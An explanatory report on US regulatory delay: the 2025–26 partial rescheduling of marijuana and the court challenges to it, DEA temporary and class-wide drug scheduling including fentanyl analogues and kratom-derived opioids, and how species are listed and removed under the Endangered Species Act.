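On December 18, 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to finish rescheduling marijuana in the "most expeditious manner" the law allowed. In April he complained that officials were "slow-walking" it. Within days the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, issued a final order that immediately moved some marijuana to Schedule III. The Justice Department presented the order as carrying out Trump's December instruction. Blanche also abandoned the stalled hearing and called a new one on all remaining marijuana, to begin on June 29 and end by July 15.

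The DEA now had to argue for a change it had long resisted. In August it filed a 50-page closing brief asking the judge, Derek Julius, to "expeditiously recommend" Schedule III and attacking the credibility of nearly every opposing witness, according to *Marijuana Rescheduling* (Hasse, 2026). *DEA Judge Pauses Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reported that Julius suspended the case in late September, after GAO criticized the agencies' lack of written scheduling policies. On October 22 he refused opponents' request to reopen the hearing, noting that the record already held over 2,500 pages of testimony. But he admitted GAO's review as evidence and let both sides argue until early November about how much weight it deserved.

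### One plant in two schedules

Blanche's April order moved marijuana in FDA-approved medicines to Schedule III, along with marijuana in any form covered by a state medical license, and left the rest in Schedule I. Flower from a licensed medical dispensary is therefore in Schedule III, while chemically identical flower from an unlicensed grower, or from a shop with only a recreational license, is in Schedule I.

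The extract used in an FDA-approved medicine even changes schedule during manufacture, moving from Schedule I to Schedule III once the manufacturer has made the finished product. Synthetic THC, a laboratory-made version of the plant's main intoxicating compound, stays in Schedule I, except for approved products that the DEA had already moved, such as the dronabinol capsule.

The DEA's published order justifies where the line falls by pointing to state supervision. Forty states license medical marijuana, and their agencies inspect growers, require records of plants and sales, and limit distribution to registered patients and their caregivers. Blanche found that this oversight already served the main purposes of federal registration. Under the order, a business can use its state license as conclusive proof that the state has authorized it, and it loses its federal registration automatically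 if the state suspends the license. Marijuana's schedule thus depends on how closely someone supervises its supply, which is not among the criteria that define the schedules. Pharmacology doesn't explain the line, since HHS had evaluated marijuana as a whole.

The Single Convention also shaped the split. It calls for production quotas and import permits, and it requires a government agency to buy growers' crops. Schedule III does not ordinarily impose all those controls, so Blanche added some of them by regulation. The DEA is to buy each licensed medical crop at a nominal price and sell it back. Unlicensed marijuana stayed in Schedule I, which kept the existing controls on it in place.

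### Whether the April order is lawful

Blanche acted under the treaty clause, which the government had used in 1972 to refuse NORML's petition. The government's case starts with the clause's wording, under which the Attorney General must act "without regard to" the usual findings and procedures. The House committee that wrote the 1970 bill also explained that he could choose any of the five schedules. The DEA set a precedent in 2018 when it used the clause to put certain FDA-approved medicines containing cannabidiol, another compound from the plant, in Schedule V.

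The government also argues that, even if the courts still follow the 1977 ruling, Blanche satisfied any duty to consult, because HHS sent its evaluation of marijuana in 2023 and he chose the schedule it recommended.

Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana are among the challengers, and they contend in their *Petition for Review* (2026) that the department followed an improper procedure and violated both the Act and the treaty. Angell (2026) reported in *Marijuana Opponents Say Trump's 'Audacious' Rescheduling Move Is Illegal* that other groups filed a brief on November 24 accusing officials of "audacious agency overreach".

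Kreit also thinks the order appears to conflict with the 1977 ruling, and there is a good argument that it does. The judges allowed the Attorney General to skip the scientific procedures only as far as the treaty required. Schedule I already satisfied the treaty, so the treaty does not seem to have required a move to looser controls. The government's fallback argument covers the consultation with HHS but not the hearing that the Act normally requires. Blanche called that kind of hearing for the rest of the country's marijuana on the day he issued the order.

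The challengers' argument from the treaty itself looks weaker. The 1977 court concluded that Schedule III would leave several treaty requirements unmet. The DEA's *Preliminary Note Regarding Treaty Considerations*, written to answer a later petition, cited that passage to argue that only Schedules I and II were possible. But the government can fill gaps in Schedule III with extra regulations, and Blanche tried to do so. If that works, the DEA could probably have done the same years earlier, so its claim was too strong.

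So far the courts have ruled only on interim requests, so whether the April order is legal remains undecided. In September an appeals court declined to suspend the order because a drug-testing industry association and a pharmaceutical company had not met the "stringent requirements" for a stay (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*). The DEA also faces legal challenges from businesses that want to use the order. On November 25 a federal appeals court stopped the agency from enforcing new restrictions on medical marijuana companies seeking federal registration (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules*).

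### What caused the delay

The DEA's demand for controlled trials explains most of its refusals, and Schedule I makes those trials harder to run. Besides the special registration, researchers need FDA approval for the study and must meet stricter security and reporting rules. In *Grinspoon v. DEA*, the 1987 case about MDMA, the First Circuit said that a drug's place in Schedule I can also discourage volunteers and university review boards. Kreit identifies a further obstacle in the DEA's requirement that a drug's chemistry be known and reproducible. Marijuana's chemistry varies from strain to strain, which no trial could change.

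The events of 2023 support this explanation. Nobody had completed the kind of trial the DEA wanted, but HHS reached the opposite conclusion by applying a different test of medical use. The standard had changed much more than the evidence. But the demand for trials can't explain why the DEA took so long to refuse, since it could have said within months that the lack of trials was decisive.

The lack of a deadline better explains the wait. The DEA took a total of about 19 years to give its first answers to the petitions filed in 1995, 2002 and 2011. Some of that time went to HHS's evaluations, which have no fixed deadline either. Delay also kept petitioners out of court, because they ordinarily could not appeal until the DEA had decided. In 2019 a group of patients told a federal appeals court that marijuana's schedule threatened their lives. The court told them to petition the DEA first, but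 kept their case open because the agency's record of delay troubled the judges.

Litigation added years to the first petition, which spent perhaps a third of its 22 years in court. But NORML sued because the government had refused to consider the petition properly, and without the lawsuits it would have ended in September 1972. Litigation matters more now, because an appeal by supporters of the change stopped the 2025 hearing and opponents could delay any final rule for years.

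Changes of administration explain the least of the delay. The DEA refused to move marijuana under both Republican and Democratic presidents (Ford, George H. W. Bush, George W. Bush and Obama). The transition of January 2025 may have prolonged the latest delay, since the appeal remained unresolved under the new administration. But the judge had paused the hearing about a week before the inauguration, and both the Biden and Trump administrations supported Schedule III.

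### The case for caution

Opponents can argue that the DEA was right to hold back, and some of their best evidence comes from HHS. In a 2022 survey that HHS used, about 30 percent of people who took marijuana nonmedically did so on 20 or more days a month. Heavy, long-term users can have withdrawal symptoms such as poor sleep, irritability and craving, which several studies found about as severe as those of tobacco withdrawal. Some products on sale contain extremely high levels of THC. A 2017 National Academies review, which Kreit cites for the drug's medical benefits, also found substantial evidence linking cannabis use to schizophrenia and other psychoses, with the highest risk among the most frequent users.

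The DEA's practice of counting users makes sense in part because a small risk to each user can cause a great deal of harm when many millions of people use a drug. HHS conceded that comparisons between drugs are unreliable, because different people use them and the measured harms often do not match the existing schedules. A large legal industry would also be hard to shrink if the evidence later turned out worse than expected. Hasse found that the opponents' closing brief cited the DEA's pharmacologist 25 times, whereas the agency's brief mentioned her once. The count suggests that her testimony was more useful to the opponents than to the DEA, but it is little evidence of how strong her testimony was.

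These harms justify controlling marijuana, but they do not show that it belongs in Schedule I. HHS's findings on dependence match the criteria for Schedule III. On overdose deaths, emergency visits and several other measures, HHS also ranked marijuana among the least harmful of the drugs it compared, well below heroin, cocaine and oxycodone. Those figures already included people who used very strong products.

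The DEA also turned down a cautious option. Young recommended Schedule II, where fentanyl is today, and that would have let doctors prescribe marijuana under strict controls. The agency refused mainly because of its test for medical use, and Dogin had said that no amount of other evidence could change the result. Concern about harm may have been a good reason to move slowly toward Schedule III, but it was not a good reason to take nine years to answer a petition.

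### What presidential pressure achieved, and what it cost

No petition had ever led the government to propose a lower schedule for marijuana. Biden's request led to such a proposal in 19 months, and Trump's order led to a partial rescheduling in just over four months. A petitioner must first persuade the DEA, while a president can ask HHS to start an evaluation and have the Attorney General sign the result. Presidential pressure also gave the new hearing a closing date, which the Act had never set. That pressure was not enough by itself, because HHS's new test depended on medical programs that states had spent decades building.

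The faster process gave both sides plausible grounds to call it unfair. Supporters of rescheduling had accused the DEA of favoring their opponents in the first hearing. For the second, the agency admitted only participants who opposed rescheduling, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). The judge therefore heard the case for rescheduling only from the agency that had blocked it for decades. Opponents testified, but Blanche had granted part of the change two months earlier without taking public comment, and a president had told his department which schedule to choose.

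The government's broadest reading of the treaty clause could affect far more than marijuana, because treaties cover the vast majority of the drugs on the US schedules, as the 1977 court noted. If judges accept that reading, a future Attorney General could move most of those drugs between schedules without consulting HHS or holding a hearing, and could use the same power to put medical marijuana back in Schedule I.

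## What happens when a new drug spreads faster than the ordinary process?

Temporary scheduling, like the treaty clause, lets the government schedule a drug without the usual scientific evaluation, but it can only tighten controls. Congress created the power in 1984, when underground chemists were selling altered versions of controlled drugs that stayed legal until the DEA finished an ordinary rulemaking.

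### How a temporary order works

The DEA must first find that placing a drug in Schedule I is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". It considers only three of the usual eight factors: the history and current pattern of abuse, how widespread and serious the abuse is, and the risk to public health. The agency notifies HHS, publishes its intention in the Federal Register and waits at least 30 days. The order can then take effect on the day it is published.

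A temporary scheduling order lasts up to two years. The DEA can extend it by one year if ordinary scheduling proceedings have begun by then, and the order ends early if those proceedings finish first, according to the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Temporary scheduling*. The Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026) sets out most of the differences between temporary and ordinary scheduling.

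| | Ordinary scheduling | Temporary scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | The findings that define the chosen schedule | Imminent hazard to public safety |
| Factors | All eight | Three |
| Accepted medical use | The DEA must decide | The DEA need not consider it |
| Role of HHS | Full evaluation; can block control | May comment; cannot block control |
| Public | Comments and, on request, a hearing | 30 days' notice; no right to a hearing |
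| Schedules available | I to V | I only |
| Duration | Indefinite | Two years, plus one |
| Direct court review | Yes | No |

A drug can therefore enter Schedule I before anyone has decided whether it has an accepted medical use. The DEA cannot use the power on a drug with FDA approval or an FDA exemption for clinical trials. This protects drugs with a sponsor, but not older, unsponsored compounds that doctors use.

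The time limit changes who gains from delay. Marijuana stayed in Schedule I as long as the DEA did nothing, but a temporary listing ends unless the DEA completes the case for a permanent one. Three years can be too short for these agencies. HHS took longer to evaluate etizolam and its relatives, which stayed controlled only because the DEA had requested the evaluation 16 months before it issued the temporary order.

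The Supreme Court upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). According to the Justice Department's brief, the DEA temporarily listed 4-methylaminorex, a stimulant that dealers called "Euphoria", on October 15, 1987. Prosecutors then charged Daniel and Lyrissa Touby with making it. The justices held that the required finding and factors gave the Attorney General enough guidance, and noted that a defendant could still contest a temporary order's legality at a criminal trial. A manufacturer who thinks an order is mistaken must therefore wait for the permanent rule or risk prosecution.

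### MDMA, 1984 to 1988

In the early 1980s some American psychiatrists gave patients MDMA, later known as ecstasy, during psychotherapy, while recreational sales grew. The DEA proposed Schedule I through the ordinary procedure in July 1984. The psychiatrist Lester Grinspoon and several colleagues asked for a hearing, but the DEA used its new emergency power to put MDMA in Schedule I from July 1, 1985. The therapists had to stop while the judge at the hearing was still taking evidence about their work.

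The judge was Francis Young, who would later side with the marijuana petitioners. In May 1986 he found that MDMA had an accepted medical use and recommended Schedule III. DEA head John Lawn rejected the recommendation and made the Schedule I placement permanent that November, reasoning that a drug without FDA approval could not have an accepted medical use.

In September 1987 the First Circuit set aside MDMA's placement in Schedule I in *Grinspoon v. DEA*, because Congress had not made FDA approval the only proof of medical use. The drug left Schedule I on December 22. The DEA put it back three months later, after adopting the eight-part test of medical use that it then applied to marijuana.

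Several appeals courts also threw out convictions that relied on the emergency order for MDMA, because the Attorney General had not formally delegated the temporary scheduling power to the DEA when the agency used it.

### Treating a near copy as controlled

A temporary order covers the substances it describes, so a chemist can alter a banned molecule and start selling again. In 1986 Congress tried to close that gap with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, usually called the Analogue Act. It lets prosecutors treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if someone intends it for human consumption and it is an "analogue" of a drug in Schedule I or II. Most courts require prosecutors to prove two things about the substance:

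- its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of the controlled drug;
- its effect on the nervous system is substantially similar or greater, or the defendant claimed or intended that it would be.

The Federal Analogue Act requires no scheduling decision, so it is fast in principle. But chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity, so opposing experts often dispute it at trial. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over the drug alpha-ethyltryptamine because the experts disagreed and an ordinary person could not have known that it counted as an analogue.

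Sellers also labeled their products "not for human consumption", so prosecutors had to prove that people were meant to consume them. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a case about "bath salts", the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove the defendant knew either that the substance was controlled or what features made it an analogue. Even after a conviction, the next jury had to decide again whether the same chemical was an analogue.

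Unlike a schedule, the Analogue Act applies only to substances meant for people to take, so a laboratory can study an unlisted chemical without a Schedule I registration. But under the Act, sellers and customers have no reliable way to find out beforehand whether a product is illegal.

### Scheduling a whole chemical class

By February 2018, the DEA had temporarily scheduled 17 relatives of fentanyl, according to *DEA Bans More Fentanyl Analogs, Months After Class-Wide Scheduling*, in Filter, a magazine critical of drug prohibition. New ones kept appearing, and in December 2017 the DEA (2017) proposed to cover "fentanyl-related substances" as a group. Its order took effect on February 6, 2018. The order described five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, such as swapping one of its rings for another or attaching a small group of atoms. Any substance that differed from fentanyl by one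 or more of those changes went into Schedule I, whether or not anyone had made it.

Ten possible changes at each of four positions would give 10,000 molecules, and the Congressional Research Service puts the real class in the thousands. More staff would not have solved the problem, because the ordinary procedure requires considering a drug's history of abuse, and a molecule that nobody has sold has none. The effects and medical usefulness of many members are also unknown. The Service concludes that this lack of information is apparently why the DEA could not permanently schedule the class itself.

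Congress can pass a statute without such findings. It extended the temporary order several times, starting in February 2020, and made the scheduling of the class permanent in July 2025 through the HALT Fentanyl Act. A health department official quoted by Filter said that the FDA "was not asked for, and did not produce" an eight-factor analysis of the class. Congress had to keep voting because the order had expiry dates, but no one had to evaluate the class during its almost seven and a half years in a provisional tier.

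Critics object that a rule based on structure will catch harmless or useful substances. This can happen because a small change to a molecule can reverse its effect. Naloxone, which revives people after an opioid overdose, differs only slightly from the powerful painkiller oxymorphone. The DEA came to regard benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, both close relatives of fentanyl, as inactive. During the debates over extending the class order, opponents told Congress that early government tests had found some inactive members of the class and one that seemed to act like naloxone. These findings show that the class is mixed, but too few members have been tested to know the proportions.

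Supporters can answer that banning a harmless substance nobody sells does little damage, whereas people die while regulators wait to identify a lethal one. This is a good argument for starting with a broad rule, but a weaker one for keeping a substance it covers in Schedule I after tests have shown it to be harmless, especially if someone is in prison for selling it.

In 2021 the Biden administration proposed a faster way to remove or downgrade a member of the class after a finding by HHS, which would also lead to a review of related criminal sentences. Congress left that out of the HALT Fentanyl Act, although it did simplify registration for researchers. A harmless member can therefore be removed only by a new statute or by the ordinary procedure, which still requires the case-by-case evaluation that Congress adopted a class rule to avoid because it was impossible.

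The rule's effect is hard to determine. GAO reported in 2021 that police had encountered far fewer fentanyl-related substances since the order. But fentanyl itself was already controlled and continued to cause deaths, and the Congressional Research Service reports 105,007 American overdose deaths from all drugs in 2023. Chemists also turned to opioids outside the class. In August 2026 the DEA temporarily scheduled four relatives of brorphine, an opioid structurally different from fentanyl.

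### The kratom opioids of 2026

Kratom is a Southeast Asian tree whose leaves act as a stimulant in small doses and a sedative in larger ones. Cara (2026) reported in *The DEA Is Cracking Down on Kratom* that about 1.7 million Americans used it in 2021, some of them to control pain or to stop taking stronger opioids. The leaf contains a lot of the compound mitragynine and very little 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH), which acts more strongly on the brain's opioid receptors. Manufacturers can convert mitragynine into 7-OH and sell it in tablets, gummies and drinks.

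The DEA first tried to control both compounds in 2016. HHS took 12 days to reply that it had no objection, according to the DEA's notice that year. Many members of the public objected, and the DEA withdrew the plan. The law gave the public no right to a hearing, so the 30-day notice period was their only opportunity to object.

A decade later, the DEA targeted concentrated kratom products but not the leaf. In July 2026 the DEA (2026) announced one notice for 7-OH above a set concentration and another for three related opioids (mitragynine pseudoindoxyl, MGM-15 and MGM-16). These three entered Schedule I on August 26. The temporary procedure was not especially quick. The DEA first wrote to HHS about the three opioids on December 15, 2025. HHS answered in 36 days, and the DEA then took more than five months to publish its notice, according to the dates in its order.

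The 7-OH order took longer because officials had to decide how much 7-OH was too much. For processed products, the July notice set the limit at 0.05 percent, or one milligram "in the article". Malkin (2026), in *DEA targets synthetic kratom-related products mitragynine pseudoindoxyl, MGM-15, and MGM-16*, noted that the notice did not define "article", which could mean one pill or a whole bottle. HHS asked the public for better data and then recommended new limits. The DEA adopted them in an order filed on December 4, to take effect on December 9, according to EconoTimes (2026).

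A product now falls in Schedule I if it has more than one milligram of 7-OH, mitragynine pseudoindoxyl or both per gram (or per milliliter of liquid). A product with less than 100 times as much mitragynine as those two compounds also falls in Schedule I. Perrone (2026) reported in *Trump officials issue ban on synthetic kratom, spare plant favored by industry* that the aim was to spare products made from the original plant.

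The ratio may not spare all of them. The DEA says that 7-OH generally makes up less than 2 percent of the leaf's alkaloids, the family of compounds that includes mitragynine. In a batch where it made up 1.5 percent, the ratio of mitragynine to 7-OH would be at most about 66 to 1, well below the limit. According to Law360's *Kratom Group Says DEA Order Could Snare Natural Wares*, the American Kratom Association, a trade group, had already sued in August over a similar problem with mitragynine pseudoindoxyl, asking a judge to exempt naturally occurring traces. The group supports banning the synthetic products, which compete with its members' leaf.

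Whether 7-OH was an "imminent hazard" depends partly on the date, because evidence of harm to people has grown since August 2025. That month, the law firm Venable argued in *FDA Announces Plan to Restrict 7-OH Opioid Products* (2025) that the government was relying mainly on animal and laboratory studies, whereas earlier emergency orders had followed clear surges in deaths, police seizures or hospital visits. Poison centers recorded 593 exposures to 7-OH in 2025 and 901 in the first half of 2026, according to *DEA Reevaluates Regulations on 7-OH and Other Kratom-Linked Opioids* (Diaz, 2026). The DEA's December order cited 169 reports to the FDA since 2023, of which 21 involved deaths, though other drugs may have contributed to some of them.

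The DEA's case for MGM-16 rested instead on a fear that sellers would switch to it once MGM-15 became illegal. The agency had found no consumer sales of MGM-16, only a website listing it for future sale. It was applying the reasoning behind the fentanyl class to a single molecule. This is sensible as prevention, but it stretches a test based on patterns of actual abuse.

### How temporary orders end

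The DEA lists its scheduling actions by date but doesn't show what became of each temporary order, so working out how often temporary control becomes permanent would mean tracing every drug. Most of the known cases ended in permanent control. MDMA, 4-methylaminorex, etizolam and its four relatives all stayed in Schedule I or returned to it. So did seven individual fentanyl-related substances. The DEA extended their temporary status in December 2024 and listed them permanently in September 2025, two months after Congress had banned the whole class. Those 14 drugs compare with two, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, whose temporary orders lapsed in 1986. All these cases happened to leave a clear record, so the proportion may not hold for the rest.

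There is reason to expect a temporary Schedule I placement to become permanent, though. *Of Course 7-OH and Cychlorphine Fit Schedule I Criteria*, in Filter, points out that all new drugs meet those criteria. A drug that reached the market a year or two ago will rarely have FDA approval or a record of accepted medical practice, and temporary placement makes both harder to obtain.

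## How does a species enter, move within and leave the US endangered list?

The Endangered Species Act sets deadlines for steps that have none under the drug law. A petition to list a species should lead to a final decision in about two years. The deadlines have not made the process fast, but anyone can sue to force an answer when the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine life, the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) misses one.

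### Two tiers and five factors

A species is endangered if it is in danger of dying out everywhere it lives or in "a significant portion of its range". It is threatened if it is likely to become endangered "within the foreseeable future". The tiers therefore differ mainly in how soon the danger is likely to arrive. Neither definition contains a number, unlike the Red List's categories. Researchers have proposed numerical rules for US listings, but *How many species in the United States warrant consideration* (Greenwald, Kemppinen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such rules have gained little or no acceptance, partly because the population data needed to apply them don't exist for most species.

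The Act instead names five factors, any one of which can justify a listing. They appear in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 4. Determination of Endangered Species and Threatened Species*:

1. present or threatened damage to the species' habitat or range;
2. overuse for commercial, recreational, scientific or educational purposes;
3. disease or predation;
4. the inadequacy of existing regulation;
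5. other natural or human causes.

The Service must decide "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available". "Commercial" data means information about trade, such as how many skins dealers sell, not the cost of a listing. Congress added the word "solely" in 1982 to keep economics out of the decision. The Service does consider costs later, when it designates critical habitat. It may leave out an area if the benefits of excluding it outweigh the benefits of including it, unless the species would go extinct as a result.

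The word "available" means that the Service must use existing data and need not commission new studies, so it often decides on limited evidence.

### From petition to final rule

The Service can start a listing itself, but in recent years most have begun with a petition.

| Stage | Deadline | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day finding | 90 days after the petition, where practicable | Listing may be warranted |
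| 12-month finding | 12 months after the petition | Listing is warranted |
| Proposed rule | Promptly after a "warranted" finding | The Service publishes its data and takes comments |
| Final rule | One year after the proposal, or 18 months if there is substantial disagreement about the data | Sufficient evidence to list; otherwise the Service withdraws the proposal |

At the 90-day stage, the Service decides whether the petition contains enough information for a "reasonable person" to think the species may qualify. The petitioner needs credible information about threats, and rarity alone is not enough. *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Revisions to the Regulations for Petitions* (Federal Register, 2016) tightened the rules to make petitions more specific. Each petition must now cover a single species, and petitioners must notify state wildlife agencies at least 30 days before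 filing.

The first hurdle is low for a well-prepared petitioner. In 2010 the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group that files many petitions, asked the Service to list 404 freshwater species from the southeastern states. The group had picked them by reading the threat descriptions in a scientific database. The Service passed 374 of them and rejected only ten for weak or contrary information. (It already considered 18 to be candidates for listing, and two were extinct.)

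At 12 months, the Service must decide whether the species meets one of the two definitions. It reviews everything known about the species, estimates how the population will respond to each threat, and considers conservation work that might offset the harm. Identifying a threat is no longer enough, because the evidence must now show that listing "is" warranted rather than that it "may be". At both stages, the burden of proof is on the case for protection, so the species stays off the list if the evidence falls short.

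*Recent Protected-Wildlife Developments* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Hart, tabulates the two wildlife agencies' decisions between August 2025 and July 2026. At the 90-day stage, the agencies passed 23 species or populations and turned down six. At the 12-month stage, they proposed to list five and found that listing was not warranted for 12. The two stages covered different species, so these figures are not a success rate, but candidates were clearly more likely to pass the first stage than the second.

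The Service may postpone a listing as "warranted but precluded" only if it is making "expeditious progress" on other species, a claim that a court can review. It postponed listing the white sturgeon of the San Francisco Estuary on this basis in July 2026. The Service must review the finding every year because the Act treats the petition as refiled on the day of the finding.

After proposing a listing, the Service must notify the affected states and counties and hold a public hearing if anyone asks for one within 45 days. If the Service lists a species over a state's objection, it gives the state a written explanation. If the Service withdraws a proposal for lack of evidence, it cannot propose the listing again without new information.

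In an emergency, the Service can skip these steps and protect a species on the day it publishes its reasons. The protection lapses after 240 days unless the Service completes an ordinary listing. In April 2022 the Service used this power to protect the Dixie Valley toad, which lives in one spring-fed wetland in Nevada, close to the site of a planned geothermal power plant. It made the listing permanent that December, just as the 240 days ran out. The DEA has up to three years to make an emergency drug scheduling permanent.

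### How long species wait

Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald (2016), in *Taxa, petitioning agency, and lawsuits affect time spent awaiting listing*, measured how long 1,338 listed species had spent in review between 1973 and 2014. The median, which some press accounts call an average, was 12.1 years, six times as long as the Act allows when an outsider starts the process. Waits ranged from six months to 38 years, according to the World Economic Forum's *Endangered species wait an average of 12 years* (2016), and plants and invertebrates waited longer than vertebrates. For example, the island night lizard waited a little over a year and the prairie fringed orchid almost 15.

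Part of this lag began before Congress added the present petition deadlines in 1982. In 1975 the Smithsonian Institution sent the government a report on more than 3,000 rare plants, which the Service accepted as a petition and then spent decades working through. But the study counted only species that reached the list, so it left out any that were still waiting in 2014 or had died out before being listed.

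For a later period, Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson (2022), in *Too few, too late*, grouped species by the date of the petition. The median wait was 5.9 years for petitions from 1992 to 1999, 9.1 years for those from 2000 to 2009, and 3.0 years for those from 2010 to 2020. The researchers suggest that the Service moved faster in the last period because it had fewer petitions to handle. But the 3.0-year median is based on just 26 cases, and it is probably far too low, because a study that ends in 2020 can include a recent petition only if it succeeded quickly. Of the 404 species in the 2010 petition, 159 were still waiting for a decision 15 years later, according to Greenwald and colleagues, so the median excludes them.

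Eberhard and colleagues also checked how many individuals were left when each species was listed. A 1993 study had found a median of 1,075 individuals in the wild for vertebrates and fewer than 120 for plants. The new study repeated the method for the 602 species listed from 1992 to 2020 that had usable data, and found no significant change in population size for plants, vertebrates or invertebrates. When an official estimate was a range, the researchers used the highest figure, so the true numbers may be lower. They suspect that most of these species had become rare long before anyone petitioned. If so, faster decisions would not have prevented most of the decline, although waiting several more years is risky for a plant species with 100 individuals left.

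Limited funding explains some of the delay. Adjusted for inflation, the Service's listing budget fell from a peak of $25.9 million in 2010 to $20.1 million by 2020. Puckett and colleagues found that the Service listed more species in years when it had more money, but that the policies of the period also affected how many it listed.

The newest counts show fewer listings. Greenwald and colleagues report that the Act protects 1,682 species in the United States and that the Service has added 32 a year on average since 1973. In the first 22 months of President Trump's second term it added three, all under court order, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Alleged Trump Policy Against Protecting Wildlife Under Endangered Species Act* (2026). Nearly 70 more species are waiting for overdue final rules on listing or habitat. The Act allows at most 18 months between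 a proposed listing and the final rule, for instance, but the Service proposed to list the alligator snapping turtle in November 2021 and had not issued the final rule five years later. The Center is a plaintiff in the lawsuit, but Holland & Hart's table also shows only three species joining the list in the year it covers.

On November 30, 2026, the Service proposed protection for six more species, including Blanding's turtle and two salamanders. Conservation groups had petitioned to protect them between 2007 and 2012, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Six Imperiled Species Proposed for Endangered Species Act Protections* (2026).

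### What petitions and lawsuits changed

When somebody sued over a missing proposal, the species had already waited 4.19 years longer than species without a lawsuit. For missing final rules, the difference was 0.70 years. Puckett and colleagues read this as a sign that plaintiffs choose the slowest cases, rather than that lawsuits delay listings. The Center for Biological Diversity, Greenwald's employer, announced the results in its *Study* (2016) and wrote in the headline that lawsuits speed up protection. In the paper's more careful abstract, Puckett and colleagues credit citizen petitions and larger budgets with moving listings forward.

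The largest legal dispute over missed deadlines was settled in 2011. The Center and another group, WildEarth Guardians, had petitioned for hundreds of species and sued over dozens of missed deadlines, and a judicial panel had combined the cases before one court in Washington. The Service promised WildEarth Guardians that by September 2016 it would either propose protection for each of the 251 species on its "warranted but precluded" list or remove that species from the list. Its agreement with the Center set a schedule for 757 species, many of which the first agreement also covered. In return, both groups accepted limits on new deadline lawsuits, and WildEarth Guardians also agreed to file fewer petitions.

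The settlements cleared the queue they targeted, the "warranted but precluded" list, which by January 2026 held only 16 species, all foreign. But Mongabay's *Endangered species often wait 12 years or more to be listed* (2016) put the backlog at more than 417 species, most of them the subject of petitions dating from 2008 to 2010. Much of the waiting had moved to an earlier stage, before the Service decided whether a species deserved protection.

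Lawsuits can also correct decisions. The Service has denied protection to 71 of the 404 southeastern species, and the Center challenged six of those denials in court. Four of the challenges led the Service to reconsider, and its new decisions are pending. A fifth is before the courts. The sixth concerned the eastern hellbender, a giant salamander, which the Service proposed to list as endangered in December 2024. The final rule is overdue, and the Center has sued again.

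Under this system, a species with an active legal sponsor can move ahead of one in greater danger that has none, and court orders take staff away from other work. Petitioners also request protection for species that turn out not to need it. The Center withdrew 139 of the 404 species it had petitioned for after surveys found more populations, smaller threats or errors in classification. Greenwald and colleagues reasonably consider that research worthwhile, although the Service and its partners had to do much of it.

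### When nobody has counted the animals

The five factors identify the relevant threats, but they do not determine what the Service should conclude when data are missing. Two appeals courts have each ruled out one shortcut for such cases.

*Tucson Herpetological Society v. Salazar* (2009) concerned the flat-tailed horned lizard, a desert reptile that freezes or buries itself when people come near, so surveys miss many of them. The Fish and Wildlife Service proposed listing it as threatened in 1993 and later withdrew the proposal three times. Studies had not shown a clear decline, so in the third withdrawal, in 2006, the Service concluded that the lizard was persisting across most of its range. The Ninth Circuit rejected this reasoning, holding that a lack of evidence for a decline does not show that the animals are doing well if the data are too poor to reveal one.

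But they did not hold that poor data require a listing. The Service reviewed the evidence again and withdrew the proposal for a fourth time in 2011.

*Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023) concerned consultation, the process in which a federal agency checks whether an activity it authorizes is likely to jeopardize a species already on the list. The National Marine Fisheries Service was assessing how many North Atlantic right whales die in lobster gear. Where the data were uncertain, it chose pessimistic assumptions because it believed Congress wanted it to give the whale the benefit of the doubt. The D.C. Circuit held that the Endangered Species Act requires the agency to determine what is likely and does not let it presume the worst case.

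The two rulings are compatible because both require an agency to determine what the evidence makes probable and forbid it to draw a conclusion from missing evidence. It is unsettled whether the lobster ruling also limits listing decisions, since the definition of a threatened species includes the word "likely" but the definition of an endangered species does not. If the evidence does not show what is probable, an unlisted species stays unprotected.

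### Leaving the list

The same five factors and the same rule about data govern removal. Anyone may petition for it, and the same 90-day and 12-month deadlines apply. The Service must also review every listed species at least every five years and decide whether it should move up, move down or leave the list. No one has a similar duty to review the drug schedules, which is partly why two expired entries stayed on them for 24 years.

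In practice, however, removal is harder. In the 48 years to late 2021, the Service declared only 54 American species fully recovered. One reason is that species have tiny populations when they join the list, but there are several others.

Before removing a species from the list, the Service has to predict what will happen once the Act's protection ends. A species may be safe only because federal law forbids people to kill it, so under the fourth listing factor the Service needs to show that state laws, land agreements or other measures will be enough afterwards. Removal therefore depends partly on a judgment about what states will do.

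A five-year review does not change a species' status by itself. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service still has to write a rule, and no deadline applies until it has proposed one. The Service keeps a queue of these cases in its *National Workplan to Address Downlisting and Delisting Recommendations* (2026), which runs to 2028. It can also miss the one-year limit for finishing a proposed rule when downlisting or delisting a species. It proposed to remove the wood storks of the Southeast from the list in February 2023 and did so in February 2026.

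The Act also requires recovery plans to include, where practicable, "objective, measurable criteria" for removing a species from the list. The criteria guide the Service but do not bind it. In *Friends of Blackwater v. Salazar* (2012), the D.C. Circuit upheld the removal of the West Virginia flying squirrel, which had not met the criteria in its plan, because the five factors determine whether a species stays listed. By the same reasoning, a species that meets its criteria can stay on the list if a serious threat remains.

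After a species leaves the list because it has recovered, the Service and the states must monitor it for at least five years, and the Service can use its emergency power if the population falls. The Service chose ten years for the wood stork (PolicyRisk, 2026).

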